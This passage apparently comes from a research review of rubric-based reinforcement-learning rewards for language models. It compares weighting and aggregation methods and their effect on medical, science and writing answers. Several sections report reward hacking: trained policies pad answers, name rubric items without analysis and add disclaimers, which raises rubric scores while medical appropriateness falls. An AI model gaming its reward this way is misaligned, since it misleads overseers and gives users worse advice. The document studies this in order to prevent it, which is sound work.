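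Adding a reward can also lower performance on another dimension. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, first with rewards for passing tests and for short, correct answers, and then with an extra reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the extra reward cut the share of faulty programs on one benchmark, CodeContests, from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the pass rate barely changed. On another, Taco, faulty programs fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. Under GRPO, pass rates rose on three of the four benchmarks, so the extra reward did not generally lower them.

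### Criteria that cannot teach

In these experiments, the sampled answers scored differently on the weighted criteria, so changing the weights could affect training. When a criterion is saturated or unreachable, all the sampled answers score the same on it and its weight makes no difference. For example, if none of the sampled answers tells the parent to seek care, raising the triage weight from 5 to 500 has no effect on that group.

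*RuACT* (2026) measured how common this is. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, with eight answers per prompt. During training, they recorded 122,768 observations, each of one criterion on one prompt. The criterion was unreachable in 25.19% of them and saturated in 35.69%, so only about 39% could affect the update.

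Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) found a similar pattern before training. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, they sampled answers from two open models to HealthBench prompts and to questions about images. Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of criteria were saturated and 20% to 33% were unreachable. Human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, and roughly half of the highest-weighted criteria gave no signal.

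"Unreachable" describes a sample of answers, not the limit of a model's ability. In *RuACT*, drawing 64 more answers per prompt produced at least one success on only 21% of the unreachable criteria. But adding the criterion to the prompt raised the rate at which answers met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, while general instructions raised it only to 3.38%. The model could already meet these criteria but rarely did so without being told.

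### Moving weight to criteria that separate answers

Tyagi and colleagues propose a method called POW3R, which shifts weight towards criteria on which the current answers differ. It first gives each category of criteria (a dimension, in effect) the same total weight. Within a category, it multiplies the stated weight of criterion $j$ by a factor that tends towards

$$\alpha_j = \text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{s_j}{\bar{s}},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right)$$

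where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on that criterion, plus a tiny correction, and $\bar{s}$ is the weighted average for the category. "Clip" means that values outside the range from 0.67 to 1.5 move to the nearer end. After each pass through the data, the factor moves a fifth of the way towards its new value. A saturated criterion therefore loses at most a third of its weight before the weights are rescaled, and still counts if some answers later start to fail it.

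Tyagi and colleagues trained each of six combinations of model and dataset three times. Giving the categories equal weight improved the rubric score by 0.8 to 1.7 points over an ordinary weighted sum, and POW3R's changing factors added another 0.8 to 2.2. On the hard part of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 29.6% with the weighted sum, 30.5% with equal category weights and 32.7% with POW3R. With an all-or-nothing reward for meeting every required criterion, every model's score ended within 0.2 points of where it started.

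POW3R also reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. That figure is rough because the researchers compared checkpoints about 83 steps apart. Other groups found smaller gains. In *RuACT*, an adaptation of the method beat plain GRPO by 0.8 points on one model and 0.2 on another.

Tyagi and colleagues stress that the method widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%, but GRPO divides by that spread, so a wider spread alone does not change the advantages. For example, if a rubric has one category and only one of its criteria varies, moving weight away from the constant criteria leaves every advantage unchanged. The benefit must come from changing the relative weights of the criteria that do vary, including those in different categories. These changes were fairly small, since the standard deviation of the factors within a category averaged between 0.06 and 0.09.

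The relative weights can also shift away from what matters. Suppose the fever rubric is a single category, with a pass rate of 5% for triage and 50% for each home-care criterion. Once the factors settle, triage has a factor of 0.78 and the others 1.14, and triage's share of the points falls from 38% to 30%. If triage has its own category, it gets half the points and its factor stays at 1. The designer's choice of categories therefore determines whether the method protects an important criterion that the model rarely passes.

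### Reviving saturated and unreachable criteria

Changing a criterion's weight can't separate answers that all receive the same verdict on it, so *RuACT* uses the criteria as hints. When a prompt has unreachable criteria, the method adds at most three of the most heavily weighted ones to the prompt and gives it to a frozen copy of the policy. The copy assigns probabilities to the next word at each point in the best ordinary answer, meaning the best one written without the added criteria. Training then moves the policy towards those probabilities, although the policy never sees the added criteria. The method takes this step only if an answer written with the added criteria scores higher overall than every ordinary answer. Only 44.86% of such answers did, which shows that meeting a missing criterion can lower the score on others.

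When a criterion is saturated, a language model proposes more specific child criteria, and the method keeps up to three on which the current answers differ. For example, "suggests frequent feeds" might become "says how often to feed" and "names signs of dehydration". The children take half of the parent's weight, so splitting a criterion does not increase its dimension's weight the way it did in the original fever rubric.

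The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.52% on four medical and science benchmarks with GRPO, 57.28% with reweighting and 59.12% with the full method. The researchers also followed 931 criteria that were unreachable at the start. After 200 steps of plain GRPO, the model met 35.02% of these criteria in at least one of eight answers, so learning on other criteria evidently carried over. With the full method, it met 42.86%.

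A control experiment in *RuACT* shows why differences between answers are not enough. The researchers compared rewards with the quality judgements of an independent model:

| Criteria used in the reward | Pairs of answers with different rewards | Agreement with judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.92% | 57.74% |
| With matching children | 88.85% | 60.77% |
| With shuffled children | 90.44% | 53.62% |

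Shuffled child criteria, which no longer matched their parents, separated the most answers but ranked them least accurately. A method that selected criteria only for varying verdicts would have chosen the shuffled ones.

### Difficulty as evidence of quality

Test designers use item response theory to estimate a candidate's ability from which questions the candidate gets right. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics, with each criterion as a question and the quality of the answer, $z$, as the ability. The probability that an answer meets criterion $j$ is

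$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half of answers meet the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given a bell-shaped distribution of quality.

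Suppose average answers meet an easy criterion half the time and a hard one about 2% of the time, and both criteria distinguish better answers from worse ones equally well. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, an answer that meets only the easy criterion gets a reward of about 0.4, and one that meets only the hard criterion gets about 0.6. An equally weighted sum would give both answers the same reward. Among criteria that most answers meet, failing the easiest one lowers the reward the most.

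On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this reward beat a weighted sum by an average of 1.7 points across four datasets, and it beat POW3R by 0.8 points. The gain over the weighted sum was 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard medical and science criteria, which incentive theory predicts a fixed weighted sum will neglect. But the average gain disappeared on two other models (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once.

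The method also discards the stated weights, so a referral worth 5 points and a clothing tip worth 2 affect the reward only through their difficulty and discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one shared quality, so that better answers are more likely to meet each one. Coverage and conciseness break this assumption when covering more means writing more. They suggest using several separate qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs.

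### What to emphasize as the policy improves

Training changes which criteria are saturated, though not always how many. In *RuACT*, the combined share of saturated and unreachable criteria stayed near 60% at every checkpoint. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to alternate between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and measured overall rewards rather than individual criteria. The share of groups in which all eight answers got the same reward was 27% to 32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

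Chen and colleagues' own method switches from training the policy to improving the rubrics when too many groups have high, nearly identical rewards. The share of tied groups was 24.5% overall and did not keep rising. Policy training before each switch lasted an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of the run and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues attribute this decrease to the improving policy reaching saturation sooner, but the method also adjusts its switching threshold towards a target of 25 steps, so the decrease does not reflect saturation alone.

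In another of their tests, leaving uninformative groups out of the policy's updates raised its average benchmark score from 70.8 to 73.0. Groups with exactly tied scores have no effect in GRPO, so the harm probably came from near-ties, where dividing by a very small spread turns trivial differences in score into large advantages.

A saturated criterion, one that every answer meets, needs no further training. If the policy starts to neglect it, the verdicts will differ again and the criterion will regain its influence. Deciding where to direct training in the meantime is harder. Weighting criteria by how much their verdicts currently differ favours those with pass rates near 50%. These may simply be the next easiest to improve, because the policy samples plenty of good and bad examples of them.

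*Focal Reward* (2026) and *CompoWorld* instead give more weight to criteria with more room for improvement. In the fever example, this would favour the referral at 5% over home care at 50%, whereas POW3R would do the opposite within a single category. But the extra weight has no effect in the many groups that contain no referral. It also raises the influence of criteria that the policy fails because they are badly written or wrong for the prompt.

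Neither a low pass rate nor varied verdicts show that a criterion is important. A designer can set which criterion takes priority directly by conditioning the reward, but this works only if the policy sometimes meets the condition. If home-care points counted only in answers with a referral, every answer in a group without referrals would score zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that group, even about home care. For those prompts, the policy first has to produce a referral, for example with the kind of hint used in *RuACT*.

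## Training experiments that keep the criteria and change how they are combined

Giving home-care points only to answers with a referral changes the rule that turns the verdicts into a reward, but leaves every criterion and weight as it was. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several such rules. The researchers trained the same models on the same medical prompts and criteria from RubricHub, so that differences between the policies would come from the rule.

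### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers scored every policy on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses criteria written for each conversation. It is the score that papers usually report and the same kind that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and training never used. These criteria measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and its verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as the average physician's did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

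With the weighted sum as the reward, 300 steps of GRPO raised the coverage of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter run and tested the model every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness had happened by step 50.

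The trained answers were about four times as long as the original ones. The trained model answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. Two judge models also compared answers without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of medical pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

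The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a loss of 8 points instead of 28. After training, that judge passed answers on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from about a quarter before training. So the policy may also have learned which answers the training judge passes too easily.

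### Measuring the incentive before training

The fever example used invented gains per unit of effort, but a developer can measure something similar. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the topic changed it by −0.4, and recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase (+1.1). If the effects add up, an answer that drops its main recommendation and mentions one extra item gains about 6 points.

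### Why a group changes the return to effort

Under conjunctive grouping, only complete groups earn credit. Let $\tilde{w}_k$ be the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. If the policy meets each criterion independently, the chance that it meets the whole group is the product of the pass rates, and the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in k} p_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

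Now let a unit of effort raise the pass rate of criterion $i$ by $\Delta_i$. Only one factor in one product changes, so the expected reward rises by

$$\frac{\tilde{w}_k}{\sum_j w_j} \; \Delta_i \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Under the plain sum, the gain was $w_i \Delta_i / \sum_j w_j$. Here, the weight of the criterion's group, multiplied by the chance that the answer meets every other criterion in the group, replaces the criterion's own weight. Improving one criterion adds almost nothing to the reward if the policy fails the rest of the group, while meeting the last unmet criterion adds nearly the group's full weight. Within a group, a given rise in pass rate adds most when it is on the criterion with the lowest pass rate, because the gain is multiplied by the pass rates of the others.

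Suppose the four home-care criteria form one group with weight 8, and triage stays on its own with weight 5. If the home-care pass rates are 0.4, a unit of effort on one home-care criterion adds 8 × 0.30 × 0.4³ / 13, or about 0.15/13, instead of 0.60/13. A unit of effort on triage still adds 0.25/13, so triage becomes the better use of the next unit. If the home-care pass rates rise above about 0.47, home care becomes the better use again. Grouping also has less effect when the policy tends to meet the grouped criteria together, because meeting one then makes the others more likely.

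When the researchers grouped the medical criteria without rewording them, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3). Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, probably because most of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice and so had no credit there to lose.

In their full method, ProRubric, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five dimensions before training, following the phases of a clinical protocol. It rewrites each dimension as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes an answer fail the dimension regardless of what else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per dimension. With these clauses, an answer that recommended a needless test lost 5.8 points.

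One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | An answer fails if, for example, it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | offers only harmless explanations |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both regions |
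| Clear communication | 20 | uses jargon without explaining it |

The reward still adds up the dimensions, so an answer that fails the emergency dimension can earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. Even an answer that sends the user to hospital fails that dimension if it doesn't say to avoid eating and drinking.

### Testing the explanations

The table shows the medical results for the smaller model. Each trained row is an average of three runs.

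| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, strict groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
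| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Implicit aggregation, which uses one overall rating, recovered nearly 40%, matching ProRubric, and scored slightly higher than ProRubric with the larger model (47.6 against 45.8). Rating each dimension from 0 to 3 also worked about as well as giving it a yes-or-no verdict. So strictness can't be what these rewards have in common, and the researchers don't claim that it is. In all of them, the policy no longer earns a separate reward for each criterion.

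In the reweighting test, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list, so if the original weights were roughly equal, tripling them would raise their share of the total weight to about 38%. In NVIDIA's length experiment, behaviour clearly shifted only after a fourfold change in weight, so a larger change might have helped here too.

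Length alone doesn't explain the difference between the rewards. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter without restoring appropriateness, although they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In a separate test, both policies had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, and ProRubric's medical answers won 83% of the blind comparisons that had a clear winner.

A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model, restored appropriateness under the weighted sum only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Appropriateness was then 49.3 and coverage was 28.4. With a penalty one quarter as strong, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. ProRubric with this weaker penalty kept most of the original appropriateness and nearly half of the coverage gain ProRubric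 made without a penalty, which may be a better compromise for medical advice than ProRubric alone.

ProRubric alone remains 17 points below the untrained model in appropriateness. The researchers attribute the gap to summing scores across dimensions, which still rewards added material. They note that the untrained model's cautious answers score high on appropriateness but fail most of the coverage criteria.

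The results depend on the criteria as well as on how verdicts are combined. In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as strict grouping did. With the added criterion, appropriateness reached 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 under an overall rating. Coverage didn't fall in the weighted-sum or ProRubric runs. The researchers leave this criterion out of their method because it is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria measure. A developer has no such reason to omit it, and the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria cause much of the harm.

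The smaller model also improved on medical questions without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score. But the same fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions from 41.1% to 36.0%, whereas reinforcement learning on science prompts raised it.

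### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

To compare subjects, the researchers trained a separate policy for each and scored it on four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates established claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how each policy's score differed from the untrained model's, and how much two edits to the untrained model's answers raised their score under the weighted sum.

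| Subject | Score change, weighted sum | Score change, ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The loss was largest in medicine, where an empty mention also raised the reward most. Science criteria, such as one that requires the derivation of a threshold energy, are harder to satisfy with an empty mention. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The policy could still raise its reward by adding correct material that nobody had requested.

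In science, strict groups of the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points in the one run tested, and an overall rating recovered 0.5 to 3.2, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. The researchers suggest that long, substantive criteria overburden a judge that has to consider them together. Rewriting the criteria one by one without grouping them recovered only about 2 points, so ProRubric's gain seems to need both rewriting and grouping.

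Whether the science answers got worse is also debatable. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the weighted-sum policy to the untrained model in 99% of the clear-cut pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained answers covered more but were more repetitive, and the two judges appear to weight completeness differently. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy despite its lower score.

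The improvement in writing remains unexplained, since the writing reward also gives high scores for added material. Users may simply have wanted longer stories or essays. Science rubrics also have fewer criteria, about 7.5 each compared with about 30 for the others. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

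Grouping treats the criteria in a group as equals. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider cases where one criterion makes sense only if another holds. An answer shouldn't get full credit for its use of evidence if it has the facts wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. They call it false credit propagation when points or penalties count even though the condition they depend on isn't met.

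Their method, GEAR, represents these conditions as a graph. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and its rubric and draws arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product runs over the conditions for criterion $i$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the fraction of the score that survives when condition $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

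Lv and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and changed only how the criteria were combined. The figures are averages over benchmarks of medical conversation, writing and legal reasoning.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Graph, dependent scores set to zero when a condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph, dependent scores reduced (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

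Strict gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes, because one wrong "no" on a condition removes the points for everything that depends on it. Where human annotators had confirmed that the condition held, GEAR kept 65% of the dependent credit, compared with 23% for strict gating.

Other tests suggest that the content of the graph matters. On the medical benchmark, a graph with randomly redrawn arrows scored 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7, while the full GEAR method scored 62.9. Writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and using an ordinary sum raised the average across the three benchmarks and both models from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR raised it to 73.3, so better wording alone achieved more than half of the gain.

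These benchmark scores come from the same kind of rubric as the training reward, and they correspond to the coverage score in the ProRubric study, which rose while appropriateness collapsed. Human annotators preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 73% of non-tied blind comparisons, which is some reassurance. But they judged how well the answers seemed to follow the rubric and did not check medical or legal facts as experts would.

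### Gating on essential criteria

A simpler design uses two kinds of criteria, essential and additional. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use it to train a model that answers questions about images. Their method, RLR3, computes a weighted sum, then sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only for answers that pass this check. This resembles the conditioned length reward, but the condition is based on essential criteria instead of a correct final answer.

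In the fever example, these rules treat the same two answers differently. Answer A gives only the referral, and answer B gives only the four pieces of home-care advice.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Triage and home care as two strict groups | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| All five criteria as one strict group | 0 | 0 |
| Triage as a weak prerequisite for home care | 0.38 | 0.37 |
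| Triage as a strong prerequisite for home care | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Triage as an essential criterion | 0.38 | 0 |

Strict grouping rewards completed groups but treats no group as more important than another, so answer B stays ahead when the criteria are sorted by dimension. The prerequisite and essential rules put the referral first because the designer specified that priority.

RLR3 beat a reward that checks only the final answer on all three training datasets. Average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR3, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the answer-only reward. These results don't isolate the effect of the gate, because RLR3 also adds the rubrics themselves and stretches closely bunched scores, and Yu and colleagues never compare it with a plain sum of the same criteria. For each method they report the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmarks, which inflates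 both methods' scores.

A strict gate may suit this setting better than the one Lv and colleagues studied. The rubrics average about three criteria, and a program checks roughly 60% of them after a model extracts the relevant value from the answer. The grading model was right on 95.0% of criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. At the same error rate, many more answers would have at least one grading error if the rubrics had about 11 criteria, the HealthBench average.

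Other methods cancel credit when an answer has certain faults, so extra content can't make up for them the way it can make up for an ordinary deduction. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any of a set of rules against reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* (2026) withdraws credit for both the final answer and the other criteria after a confirmed pitfall.

### When every answer gets the same reward

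The stricter the rule for combining criteria, the more often all the answers in a group tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose the rule rewards only answers that meet every criterion, and a policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently. With five criteria, about a third of its answers meet them all, and 96% of groups of eight contain at least one such answer. With 30 criteria, about one answer in 800 meets them all, and only 1% of groups contain one.

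The single-dimension variant of ProRubric comes close to this problem, since about two thirds of its groups received identical rewards. It matched the full method on appropriateness but gained less coverage (33.5 against 35.0), which the researchers attribute to the weaker signal. When Tyagi and colleagues required all criteria to be met at once, their models' scores hardly changed.

Strict rewards have worked better for instruction following, where the criteria are the user's own requirements. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, and tested the share of answers that met every requirement:

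| Reward | Complex instructions | Requirements from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of requirements met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but that reward's three category scores average 52.8. The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, though the fractional one did better on requirements from earlier turns. This setup favoured the all-or-nothing reward because the benchmark gives no partial credit and because the model already met every requirement in about half of its answers, so most groups would have contained both successes and failures.

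*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) makes the same comparison with three smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with the all-or-nothing reward than with the fractional reward on all seven measures, including the fraction of requirements met. Results for Qwen3-4B were mixed. The fractional reward made training unstable for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 56.9% on one benchmark with that reward and 66.8% with the all-or-nothing reward. The paper attributes this to ambiguity, since two answers that meet entirely different requirements can get the same fractional reward.

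Partial credit keeps more differences between answers. For tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the fraction of criteria met, so that partly successful answers still earn some credit. Reducing graded scores to yes or no also loses differences. When Fan and colleagues did this to Mistral-7B's scores before adding them up, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4%, largely because of ties.

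A designer can keep the groups and still give partial credit within them. ProRubric's version with ratings from 0 to 3 did this with almost no loss in appropriateness, although its answers were about 17% longer than the strict version's.

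## Training runs examined dimension by dimension

A developer who watches only the total reward can't tell which dimensions are improving and which are getting worse. The judge's verdicts on individual criteria show this, and two research groups have used them to examine runs in which the total kept rising. Both groups trained on RubricHub, with an ordinary weighted sum as the reward.

### Judge error and gaps in the rubric

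Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open model, in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded answers from saved checkpoints against the same criteria, so any difference between the panel's grades and the training judge's comes from the judges.

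At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint was rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the points the policy gained late in training were undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policy size made little difference in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, where the share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

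A panel of frontier models is expensive to run, so the researchers looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising.

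To find out what the rubric itself was missing, the researchers compared the original 7-billion-parameter model with the one trained on medical prompts under the better judge. The panel of three models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training on these prompts and on HealthBench.

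| Dimension | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Judge error can't explain this reversal, because the same models gave both sets of preferences. The overall rating fell in all four main runs, but by less than half as much with the better training judge.

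However, the instructions for the judges without the rubric favoured the original model's shorter answers. These judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is reasonable for medical advice. The researchers checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, so the 78.4% still rests on the ratings of three language models.

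The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where answers became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts. This difference in length is a likelier explanation than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues connect with the weaker reversal. The same trained model was tested on both sets of prompts, and HealthBench's rubrics weren't used to train it, so those rubrics can't explain why ratings given without any rubric fell less on HealthBench.

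### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Some criteria do both, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) classifies these as absence-based, even if most of the criterion describes required content. It classifies "correctly states that X" as presence-based, because the judge only has to look for one specific fact.

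One RubricHub prompt asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer it, but the rubric, reproduced in *Rubric Dropout*, has 16 criteria. Fourteen call for particular content or wording, including a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury that must each appear at least twice. The other two call for a brief answer that stays on the subject.

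Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and criteria that fitted neither type carried the rest. On HealthBench, the presence-based and absence-based shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The next table shows how often the model met each kind of RubricHub criterion before and after training.

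| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claims | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| General correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
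| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose by 14.9 points, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell by 2.0. Among the presence-based criteria, specific claims and safety disclaimers started at similar levels. As incentive theory predicts, disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose by about 35 points, while specific claims rose by only 13. Lists and disclaimers together carry about a quarter of the total weight but account for about 6 points of the 13.5-point rise in the overall score, as much as specific claims, which carry half the total weight.

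The small weight on absence-based criteria is only part of the problem. If the two types of criteria had carried equal weight, the trained model's answers would still have scored about 6 points higher than the original's. Scores on the general correctness criteria even rose slightly, although the judges without the rubric thought factual correctness had declined. So the rubric's few prohibitions seem to miss much of what those judges disliked. Training with a different weighting would also have produced a different model, and this calculation can't show how that model would have behaved.

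The researchers then compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training, so that differences between easy and hard prompts would not distort the results. Meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but its correlation with the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost exactly zero. Answers that met more of these criteria therefore seem to have contained more errors because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable, though a patient could still act on one of the extra errors.

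Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. They suggest testing the explanation by reweighting the criteria or adding penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up separate criteria.

### A falling dimension inside a rising total

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* follows individual dimensions through training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts for 600 steps, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 61.75% to a peak of 70.79%, then fell to an average of 67.41% over steps 400 to 600, even though the total rubric reward kept rising. The model was still better than before training, but it had lost more than a third of its gain.

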